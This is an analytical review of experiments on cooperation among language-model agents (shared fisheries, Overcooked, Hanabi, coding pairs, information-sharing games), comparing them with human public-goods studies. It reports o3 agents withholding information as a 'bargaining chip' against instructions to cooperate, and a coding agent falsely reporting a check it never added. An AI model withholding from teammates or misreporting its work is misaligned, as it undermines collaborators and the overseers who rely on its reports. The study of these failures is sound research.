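Fear can't be the whole explanation, because predicting agents outlasted plain ones on average, and by a wide margin at the lake. Two more elaborate methods of prediction had opposite results. Agents that tested hypotheses about the others' strategies reached 46.5 percent survival, while those that inferred the others' intentions reached only 16.4 percent. An agent's expectations of its neighbours may matter more than whether it makes predictions.

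It is also unclear what the scene-reading prompt gave the agents. It tells them to identify targets that they cannot share, to "take your share by role" and to expect the others to take the rest. A fisher could treat this as help in analysing the problem, as a norm of fairness, or as an assurance that the others will hold back. Any of these might prevent overfishing, but only the first would improve the fisher's foresight. In one published example, an agent said that dividing the catch was necessary to sustain long-term income, a reason that a patient, selfish fisher could also give.

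Without the prompt's step about roles, survival fell to 58.1 percent because the agents divided the whole stock among themselves instead of the half that would grow back. They were still sharing, so a norm of fairness was not enough without the right calculation. Agents that acted on predictions reached only 39.1 percent even when they received both steps. A prompt that asked for fair shares without any analysis would test more directly how much the norm contributes, but Yuan and colleagues did not include one.

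Scene-reading agents sometimes destroyed the resource in a way that could easily be mistaken for betrayal. In games extended to 120 months, half of the pasture runs had ended by month 12 and half of the river runs by month 28. The agents harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount for months, then took nearly everything at once. In that final month, they divided the whole stock by the number of agents instead of dividing half of it, as they usually did.

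## Misjudging a partner in games with a shared score

In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same score, so even a selfish agent does best by helping the team. Greed therefore can't explain a bad result, though it is always a possible explanation when agents take all the fish from a lake. If the team does badly, either the agents can't play the game well or they can play it well but not with each other.

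This reasoning holds only if the agents pursue the score. Researchers who train an agent from scratch can reward it with the team's score, so that training favours whatever raises it. A language-model agent only reads about the score in its prompt, and it may pursue something else, such as finishing its own part of the job. Some models withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

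### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced a standard common-payoff test, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks make onion soup in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions into a cooker, which takes 20 time steps to make the soup. One of them must fetch a plate, put the soup on it and carry it to the delivery counter, which earns both cooks 20 points.

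The recipe is simple, but each cook's best next move depends on what the other is doing. While the soup cooks, one cook could fetch a plate and the other could collect onions for the next soup. If both fetch plates, the next soup starts late. The cooks also can't walk through each other. In the layout called Cramped Room, they share a few squares of floor, and in Coordination Ring, they move around a narrow loop and get stuck if they meet head-on. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, and neither can make soup alone because one can reach only the onions and plates and the other can reach only the cookers and the delivery counter.

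Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with copies of themselves came to expect every partner to play as they did, and scored much lower when they played with people. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Forced Coordination, two copies of an agent trained by playing with itself averaged 152 points. Another agent had practised with an imitation of human play, which should have prepared it for people, but with a human-like partner it averaged only 59 or 77 points, depending on which side of the counter it started. Part of the difference is that the human-like partner was a weak cook, which averaged at most 31 points when paired with a similar imitation of human play.

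In the card game Hanabi, players build five coloured sequences of cards, numbered 1 to 5, and together score a point for each card they place, up to 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and each hint about colour or number uses one of a limited supply of tokens. Two copies of an agent called the Simplified Action Decoder averaged 23.7 points, and agents trained by a different method, Off-Belief Learning, reach 24.1 with their own copies, so both kinds can play almost perfectly. But when the two kinds were paired with each other, they averaged 11.3 or 8.0, depending on the version of the Off-Belief agent.

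The difference comes from how they use hints. An agent that learns by playing with itself can develop a private code, in which it hints about one card to signal what its partner should do with another. Off-Belief Learning trains agents to give hints that carry only their literal meaning. Each average with an unfamiliar partner comes from three games, but the drop is large, and selfishness could not cause it.

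### Reading a partner's intentions

Agashe and colleagues also tested language models in these kitchens, without training them on the game. The table lists each agent's average score when paired with a copy of itself.

| Layout | Better of two trained agents | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 216.9 | 173.3 | 160.0 | 33.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 140.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
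| Forced Coordination | 169.5 | 180.0 | 120.0 | 66.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 140.1 | 160.0 | 160.0 | 53.3 |

In the fifth layout, Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-4-turbo scored 260, also beating the trained agents. These models are now old, but the best of them could already play a kitchen layout about as well as agents trained on it.

The models did much worse at Hanabi. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points, GPT-4o 8.3 and GPT-3.5 1.3, while trained agents scored about 24. Agashe and colleagues suggest two reasons. Hanabi leaves little room for error, because three wrong cards end the game. Its players also have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint, whereas an Overcooked agent can usually find a sensible next step by looking at the kitchen.

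To separate these abilities, the researchers wrote 198 multiple-choice questions, three for each of 66 situations from four cooperative games. One question was about the environment, one was about what the partner intended or needed, and one was about joint planning, meaning the best next action for the team. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, answered more than 80 percent of the environment questions correctly. Most models did worse on partners' intentions, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did well. No model reached 40 percent on joint planning, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

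The planning result is odd because an agent has to choose its next action at every turn of Overcooked, where GPT-4-turbo did well. The likely reason is that the researchers picked tricky situations with a single best answer. In an ordinary game of Overcooked, many moves are good enough and a poor one wastes only a few steps. The questions may therefore reveal weaknesses that seldom matter there but matter a great deal in Hanabi.

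Another of the four games tests whether an agent will take a risk for its partner. Two agents must repair two generators in different rooms to open an exit while an adversary hunts them. The team wins if either agent escapes, so one agent may need to lure the adversary away or stay behind, and it loses nothing under the rules if it does. The team escaped in 83% of runs when GPT-4-turbo first wrote down an interpretation of its partner's actions or position, and in 50% without that step.

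The extra step changed neither the agent's goal nor its reward, so some of the failures apparently came from not considering what the partner needed, even if an agent running for the exit while its partner was in trouble might look selfish to an observer. The evidence is thin because there were only three runs in each of two layouts, so the two rates amount to five escapes out of six and three out of six. The step also gives the model more text to think in, which might have helped whatever the text was about. In Hanabi, the same step raised GPT-4-turbo's average from 10.3 to 13.3.

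The language models adapted well to unfamiliar partners. With a human-like partner in Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo scored between 80 and 200 points and did better than the agent that had practised with imitated human play in nine of the ten combinations of layout and starting side. In Hanabi it averaged 13.7 points with a copy of itself, and 15.0 or 12.0 with the Off-Belief agents that had halved the Simplified Action Decoder's score. GPT-4-turbo had never developed a private code through practice, so it didn't depend on its partner knowing one. Its score with a copy was also lower than the Decoder's, so it had fewer points to lose, and a partner that plays better than a copy would raise its score.

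### How deeply to think about a partner

Failing to consider a partner can cause trouble, but thinking harder about the partner does not always fix it. As the last section described, two copies can foil each other by making the same prediction. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, argue that the outcome of such reasoning depends on how the two agents' depths of reasoning fit together.

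They define a depth-0 agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. A depth-1 agent assumes that its partner is at depth 0, predicts what the partner will do and picks the best response. A depth-2 agent does the same but assumes that its partner is at depth 1. A depth-1 or depth-2 agent is therefore right about its partner's depth only if the partner is exactly one level below it.

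In one game, two agents repeatedly and simultaneously choose A or B. They score 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A. A depth-0 agent expects its partner to choose A again, so it switches to B. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two depth-0 agents will therefore keep switching together, and two depth-1 agents will both keep choosing A, so neither pair ever scores. A depth-0 agent paired with a depth-1 agent scores on the next round, because only the depth-0 agent switches.

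Mu and colleagues tested this with agents using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The table includes a task in which two agents pass each other on a narrow grid, a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, and 15 rounds of the choice game. Each figure for a mixed pair is an average over the two ways of assigning the agents to positions.

| Depths of the pair | Choice game, points out of 75 | Narrow grid, steps (limit 30) | Overcooked, steps (limit 100) |
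|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The same depth-1 agent scores 0 with one partner and 75 with another. Evaluators who pair a model only with copies of itself could therefore conclude that it can't cooperate when it only needs a different partner.

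The proposed remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do, then checks after every move which predictions were right. One variant relies on the prediction for whichever depth has produced the fewest errors so far. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 or 75 in the choice game, so it lost at most one round. But two such agents together scored 0, since each kept adjusting to the other in the same way.

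A second variant picks among the three versions at random, multiplying a version's weight by about 0.37 each time it is wrong. Two of these agents averaged 68 points, because their random picks eventually differed.

The gains with a variety of partners in Overcooked were smaller. The first variant averaged 48.1 steps, compared with 56.0 for the best fixed-depth agent and 49.1 for an agent trained on Overcooked. Matching depths also mattered less when the choice game had three options, two of which would avoid whatever the partner chose. In that test, mismatched pairs averaged between 35 and 66 points. However, Mu and colleagues also made the model's choices more random, and either change could have helped the mismatched pairs.

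### Knowing what a partner is doing and carrying on regardless

A correct prediction helps only if the agent acts on it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that duplicated their partner's work even though they knew what the partner was doing. The kitchens served more than onion soup, and each agent did multi-step tasks such as chopping or washing up. An agent might notice halfway through a task that its partner had started the same one, and finish it anyway.

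The researchers' agent keeps a probability for each task that its partner might be doing. It updates them by Bayes' rule:

new probability of task s ∝ old probability of s × probability of the observed actions if the task is s.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is washing up with probability 0.8 and chopping with probability 0.2. The partner then steps towards the chopping board, which it would do with probability 0.1 if washing up and 0.7 if chopping. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.08 for washing up and 0.14 for chopping, so chopping is now more likely, at 64 percent. If the agent was confident in its earlier guess, this surprise makes it stop its own task and ask the language model for a new plan.

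The comparison below is with ProAgent, a similar language-model agent that lacks this mechanism. Both used GPT-4o.

| Measure | Agent | Open kitchen | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's task | ProAgent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| | With updating | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Right about the partner, but chose an unhelpful task | ProAgent | 41% | 38% | 47% |
| | With updating | 20% | 28% | 42% |
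| Did the same task as the partner | ProAgent | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| | With updating | 15% | 23% | 37% |

The two agents understood their partners equally well, but the one that interrupted itself wasted less effort. With partners that favoured plating and washing, its average reward in the open kitchen was 1533, compared with 732 for ProAgent. Adding the probabilities to the model's prompt without the interruptions gave an average of 1190, and using the interruptions without the added text gave 1405. Rewards varied by several hundred points between runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps.

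An agent that replanned every ten steps earned nearly the same reward as the surprised agent, averaging 1490, but it made 43 new plans per run while the surprised agent needed only two. With partners that favoured chopping and filling pots in the open kitchen, the surprised agent scored 337 to ProAgent's 388. Trained agents still did better in most settings, and no GPT-4o agent averaged more than 19 points in Forced Coordination.

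Agents that share a score can still have different goals, as the partners in these experiments did. Their training had rewarded them for favourite chores, such as washing plates, as well as for delivering dishes. A partner like this may wash plates while the team needs rice, without misjudging anyone or being hostile to the team. Goel and colleagues could recognise the preference because they had created it, but someone watching an unfamiliar agent would have only its behaviour as evidence.

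Agents can also fail in cooking games without misreading a partner. In *DUOCOOK*, a cooking game by Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026), one model controls both cooks. It chooses each cook's next move separately, but its prompt includes what the other cook is doing. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 35 percent of orders, and a scripted program given the location of everything completed 21.3 percent. The models had to find the stations in a picture, schedule several dishes at once and cope with moving floors, all at a low reasoning setting. Someone who saw a similar score from two separate agents might wrongly conclude that the agents had misread each other.

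### Teams with a job to do

Agents that write software together are also meant to share a goal. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams at work into 14 types. The records came from seven systems that divide jobs such as programming and mathematics among several agents. Problems with the system's design, such as agents that disobey the task's specification or repeat steps, made up 44.2 percent of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 percent, and poor checking of the result for 23.5 percent.

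"Misalignment" here means that the agents failed to work together. It includes failing to ask for clarification, ignoring a colleague's input and withholding information. These labels describe what an agent did but not its motive, which could be indifference.

The category also doesn't measure how often agents misjudge each other. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reviewed 242 of the records with this label. They found only 39 in which one agent clearly overlooked what another knew, believed or intended, and in which there was enough evidence to say what the agent should have done instead. In one, a supervisor agent offered account passwords to an agent that needed an access token for Spotify. The real number of misjudgements may be higher, since some records were too ambiguous to count. But in another 36, there was no partner with a relevant state of mind to misjudge.

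The systems in the collection also shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the 14 types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private context. Such agents have other problems, including never discovering what a colleague can do.

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested pairs of coding agents working without a coordinator. Each of the 652 tasks asks for two new features in the same piece of software. The features are compatible, but the code for them usually overlaps. Each agent receives the description of a different feature, works on its own copy of the code, and can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

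The table compares the number of tasks that pairs completed with the number that a single agent completed when it had to write both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

MiniMax-M2 was much better at coding than either Qwen model but lost the largest share of its successes when it worked in a pair. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because a single agent could read both feature descriptions while each partner had to learn about the other feature through messages. However, agents most need to understand each other when each has information the other lacks.

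Pairs that could send messages had fewer clashes when the researchers merged their code, but did not complete significantly more tasks than pairs that couldn't. The agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messages. Clashes occurred in 29.4 percent of runs where the agents sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 51.5 percent of the other runs. Pairs that avoided clashes also mentioned specific line numbers more often. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one case, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their code would use.

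To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent explained its work, but its partner acted as if that work did not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Poor communication | 26% | Agents failed to share plans, answer questions or report progress |

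Some of these failures look like bad faith. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. In another, an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply. But the agents gained nothing from these failures, because a missing check or an unanswered question could make the whole task fail.

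The researchers describe all three causes as gaps in capability, but reading the runs could not establish this. Their categories did not include an agent that understood its partner and did not care. The prompt also told each agent to implement its own feature while avoiding clashes, so an agent might have treated its partner's success as outside its job. Khatua and colleagues offer another hypothesis to explain the wrong expectations. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent on a separate copy of the code can't check what its partner says it has written. If so, the wrong expectations would come from the agent's caution.

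On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Group size seems to affect newer models less, at least in other work. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, average success fell only from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four, and strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable.

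Pairs of coding agents have also improved. According to *Relic* (2026), the strongest published system of plain partners completes 59.1 percent of the 469 CooperBench tasks used in the comparison. *Relic*'s own method, which treats the two agents as peers who each own a feature, completes 79.1 percent.

A smaller comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, throughout. On 47 tasks, a single agent completed 26, two plain partners completed 13, and two partners organised by *Relic*'s method completed 28. The plain partners still completed only half as many tasks as one agent alone, and organising them closed that gap without changing the model. This would be surprising if the plain partners had failed because the model was unwilling to help.

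## Experiments that separate unwillingness from inability

An experimenter can test whether motives explain an agent's cooperation by removing everyone the agent might help and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Economists did this with people more than twenty years ago because they suspected that some of the generosity in their experiments was a mistake.

### Giving money to computers

The experiments used a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or pay it into a fund that benefits everyone. In the version that Houser and Kurzban (2002) used in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, each of four players received 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it. A token in the fund paid half a cent to each of the four players, including the one who contributed it. If a player contributes c tokens and the other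 three contribute C between them, the player earns, in cents,

50 − c + 0.5(c + C) = 50 − 0.5c + 0.5C.

Each contributed token costs its giver half a cent, whatever the others do, and gives the other three players a total of 1.5 cents. A selfish player who understands these payoffs contributes nothing.

The 20 people who played with one another contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens. To find out how much of this was kindness, Houser and Kurzban had 32 other people each play with three computers. These participants knew that their partners were computers whose contributions were fixed in advance, and before each choice they learned how much the computers would contribute that round. Giving could not help another player or encourage anyone to give more later, yet they contributed 28.6 percent of their tokens. Since 28.6 is 54 percent of 52.8, Houser and Kurzban attribute about half of the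 contributions in the ordinary game to confusion.

The calculation assumes that people are equally confused with humans and with computers. Between the first round and the last, contributions fell from 62 to 51 percent among humans and from 46 to 14 percent with computers. Houser and Kurzban infer that fading confusion can explain the whole decline among humans. But the gap between the two groups, which is supposed to measure kindness, grew from 16 to 37 percentage points, and nothing in the game gave people an obvious reason to become kinder. People may have learned faster with computers because they knew in advance what their partners would do. If so, confusion explains more of the giving among humans than the calculation suggests. Houser and Kurzban also mention that it may explain less, since some people may have given to computers to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenters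 money.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, kept the human partners but removed the reward for helping them. He paid some participants by how their earnings ranked in a group of five, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. This fixed the group's total pay, so contributing could only help others overtake the contributor. Other participants saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings, which let him separate the effect of paying by rank from the effect of knowing one's rank. He classified 43 percent of the decisions to contribute as kindness and 33 percent as confusion, and the remaining 23 percent could have been either.

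Andreoni suspected that contributions decline because kind players give up when others don't return the favour. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested this with 616 participants by varying what they saw after each round. A disappointed giver should react to what the others contributed, while a confused player who is learning the game should react to earnings. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points a round in groups that saw only their earnings and by 1.9 points in groups that saw only one another's contributions, which favours learning over disappointment as the explanation.

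Economists also use the game to sort people into types, including "conditional cooperators", who give more when others do. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same types among people playing with computers, and found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger test, in which 845 people stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by their partners, once for human partners and once for computers. They offered computers 89 percent as much as humans. Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would.

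Some researchers doubt that confusion matters this much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and found that they gave significantly more to humans than to computers. The researchers suggest people may have given to computers mainly because of social norms. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling participants which choices maximise their own income and the group's made no significant difference to what they gave, which is hard to explain if they had been giving by mistake.

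On the other side, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in one of Wang's experiments still got a basic question wrong after the training. They did not recognize that the contribution that earns a player most in a round is the same whatever the others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with less training, so they could not show that the training had removed the confusion. The dispute is partly about what a gift to a computer means, since someone who shares out of habit may share with a machine too, and Houser and Kurzban's method would count that person as confused.

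Observers of all these experiments risked mistaking error for kindness, whereas observers of AI agents usually mistake it for selfishness. Andreoni explains that the selfish choice in a public goods game is to give nothing, so a confused player can err only by giving too much. With shared resources such as fisheries, he notes, a confused user can take too much or too little. GovSim's fishers made both kinds of mistake.

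### Information that costs nothing to share

Yadav and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI agents by letting software take over part of each agent's job. Ten copies of one model worked for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Between them, they held 100 pieces of information, such as one region's market data. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Completing a task earned $10,000, and a new task then replaced it. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could send unlimited requests and replies, and they kept a copy of anything they sent.

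The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and to maximise the system's overall revenue. The program credited the revenue from a task only to the agent that completed it, so sharing neither raised nor lowered the sender's own total. A purely selfish agent would therefore have no reason either to share or to refuse. An agent that followed the instructions would always share.

Agents that play perfectly request everything they need in one round and complete their tasks in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore complete 200 tasks in 20 rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A scripted program averaged 204, slightly more because pieces spread as agents share them, so an agent sometimes already holds what a new task requires.

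In one variation, the software sent requests on every agent's behalf to the listed holders of each missing piece, and the agents decided whether to answer. Lack of skill in asking could no longer lower output, so Yadav and colleagues interpret low output in this variation as unwillingness to share. In another variation, the software answered every request truthfully. Agents could not withhold anything, so low output suggested a lack of skill in asking for information or submitting finished tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the 204 tasks, averaged over five runs.

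| Model | Normal game | Automated requests (tests willingness) | Automated replies (tests skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily when software did the asking, but it struggled to get what it needed for its own tasks. Its results in the normal game alone would have placed it among the less cooperative models. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern. It completed nearly every possible task when replies were automatic, so it could clearly play the game, but its teams did badly whenever members depended on one another to share.

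Even partial withholding can nearly stall a team here because each task needs four pieces. In the normal game, o3's agents answered about 60 percent of requests. If an agent needs all four pieces from others and each request has a 60 percent chance of success, it gets all four only 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). This is a rough estimate, since agents can ask again in later rounds.

### Why o3-mini did worse with help

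The same test classifies o3-mini as unwilling, but its output fell by two thirds when requests were automated. This is strange because automation only spares the agents a chore, so a model that shares as before should do at least as well as in the normal game. The table compares o3-mini with o3.

| | o3-mini, normal game | o3-mini, automated requests | o3, normal game | o3, automated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
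| Requests answered truthfully | 94.6% | 76.5% | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| Completable tasks submitted | 95.4% | 60.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

The second row is hard to explain if o3-mini was simply unwilling. Once an agent holds all four pieces, submitting the task earns money for both the agent and the team, so neither a selfish agent nor a cooperative one has any reason to delay. Yet with automated requests, o3-mini's agents left about four in ten of these tasks unsubmitted. Perhaps they had so many requests that they lost track of their own work, which would be a lack of skill.

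The number of messages only modestly supports this explanation. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, but mostly because fewer tasks were completed. Multiplying the averages suggests that total messages rose from about 450 to about 820 a run. By the same estimate, Gemini-2.5-Pro's agents handled about 630 messages when requests were automated, and they completed 99 percent of the possible tasks. These totals are rough and may leave out the automated requests themselves. The software also repeated its requests every round until the agent had the piece, so slow sharing could cause a backlog as well as result from one.

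The 94.6 percent may also overstate o3-mini's generosity. It includes information that agents sent without being asked, and a separate set of results for the normal game gives o3-mini a response rate of 70.5 percent. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini did not become less willing to answer when requests were automated, but it was always less generous than the 94.6 percent suggests.

Failure to submit can't explain the whole shortfall. If o3-mini's agents had submitted every task they could complete, they would have finished about 58 tasks instead of 35, plus some of the new tasks that would have replaced them. That is still far below 204, so many pieces did not arrive. It is unclear from these figures whether the agents decided not to send them or overlooked the requests.

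### What the agents wrote

Each agent also had to write down its "private thoughts" every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for signs of deliberate withholding. They counted phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first, but left out phrases that might be innocent, such as "wait for a response". The counted phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 percent of o3-mini's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

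This makes it likely that o3 and o3-mini failed for different reasons. o3-mini's thoughts came from runs that averaged only 27 tasks, so a sample of its better games can't explain why such language is nearly absent. An agent can withhold information without writing that it is doing so, but there is little evidence that o3-mini intended to, and there are signs that it was overloaded. It should probably not count as a clear case of unwillingness.

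The case is much stronger for o3. One of its agents called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the prompt had asked for cooperation. But the keyword count may exaggerate how often o3 chose to bargain. The prompt included each agent's earlier thoughts, so an agent that once thought of trading could keep repeating the idea for the rest of the game. The search also didn't check what words meant, so it could count "leverage" even when it only meant "use".

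Some of o3's withholding may have come from misunderstanding the rules. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep their copies. In their published sample prompt, Yadav and colleagues instruct agents to "transfer" information and do not mention that the sender keeps it. An agent could discover this by checking its own list after sending something, but one that held back from the start might not find out. An agent that expects to lose what it sends has more reason to bargain. Even so, an agent that cared only about the team's revenue would usually have sent colleagues the pieces they needed and it didn't, so this misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

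The low submission rate in o3's games is also hard to attribute to unwillingness. In the normal game, its agents submitted fewer than half of the tasks they could complete, but they submitted all of them when replies were automatic. Bargaining may have distracted them from their own work. If so, their uncooperative approach also made them less competent.

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 20 hardly changed o3's share of the possible output, which went from 17 to 18 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65 to 51 percent. Yadav and colleagues describe a larger drop, in which nearly every model submitted far fewer of the tasks it could complete. But their figures for 20 agents equal completed tasks divided by 400, a different measure from the one they used for 10. Adding agents did make the work harder for some willing models, though less than those figures suggest.

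### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first explicitly told agents in the prompt to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, in case comparing scores had made the agents competitive. The table lists the average number of tasks completed.

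| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
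| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit steps help models that lack skill and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The results fit this pattern only loosely. Only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the steps. GPT-5-mini looked almost as unwilling as o3 in the automated tests, at 18.6 percent with automated requests and 95.3 percent with automated replies, but the steps helped it more than the bonus did. Gemini-2.5-Flash had trouble getting what it needed, but an explicit instruction to request everything raised its output by only a fifth.

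Explicit steps and bonuses don't cleanly separate inability from unwillingness, partly because each can affect both. "Send what others request" teaches a model what to do, but it is also an order to share, and a model that had treated sharing as optional may obey it. A bonus motivates sharing, but it also draws attention to sharing and signals that the designers want it, which could help an agent that had overlooked the requests or thought it would lose its copy.

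The details of o3's improvement suggest that this happened. With the bonus, its agents answered 69 percent of requests, up from 60, and submitted 77 percent of the tasks they could complete, up from 45. The bonus did not reward submission, so part of the gain came from better handling of work the agents already had good reason to do. The result still shows that o3's teams could do far better without a more capable model or any help with the work.

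Hiding information gave o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini their largest gains. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing rivals' revenues had made these models defensive. It is equally possible that the shorter prompt was easier to follow, especially if o3-mini had been overloaded. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15 percent worse with less information, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

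### Starting agents off as altruistic or selfish

Another approach is to change the agents' motives while keeping the task the same. If the agents can manage a resource, their motives should affect how long it lasts. If they fail regardless of their motives, they probably lack a necessary skill.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulation of fishing on a shared lake. Each agent started with a short statement of belief, either altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. Groups were altruistic, selfish or mixed. Unlike in GovSim, the prompt did not explain how catches affected later income, so agents had to learn this from experience. They could also punish one another and vote on a shared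 norm.

Each round the fish stock grew by rS(1 − S/K), where r is the growth rate, S is the stock left after fishing and K is the most the lake can hold. In GovSim the stock doubles each round. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, at rK/4. In the harsh lake r was 0.2, so the group could sustainably take at most 5 percent of the lake's capacity each round. In the rich lake r was 0.6 and the limit was 15 percent. The agents also had to eat, and a run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

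In the harsh lake, groups using Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Groups using smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs, as one would expect if those models lacked the skill to act on good intentions. The difference between models in the effect of starting beliefs was statistically significant, although each combination had only ten runs.

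In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. The model used accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, and the starting beliefs for only 2 percent. Groups using DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than all the others. Long survival was therefore an unreliable sign of goodwill in these groups.

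The starting beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for motives because they give practical advice along with a goal. "Preserve the lake" implies a small catch, and "maximise your catch" a large one. Gupta and colleagues also simulated simple rule-based agents for comparison. These agents showed the same reversal between the two lakes, and their "altruism" consisted of settings such as a lower limit on their catch. The language-model agents also revised their beliefs as they went along, so a small effect could mean the original motive had worn off.

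Gupta and colleagues reran the simulation with three of the models. In one variation, agents could vote on a norm but could not learn from more successful neighbours. Surprisingly, groups that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds on average in this variation, compared with 27 for all groups. Selfish agents apparently managed the lake well when the group had a rule to follow and nobody could copy a neighbour's short-lived success.

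### Comparing the tests

Identifying a motive from behaviour always requires some assumption about how the agent plans. Different tests rely on different assumptions, so it helps to try several on the same agent, as the contrast between o3 and o3-mini illustrates. The table includes the tests from earlier sections, such as giving one person sole use of a fishery or telling agents the sustainable catch.

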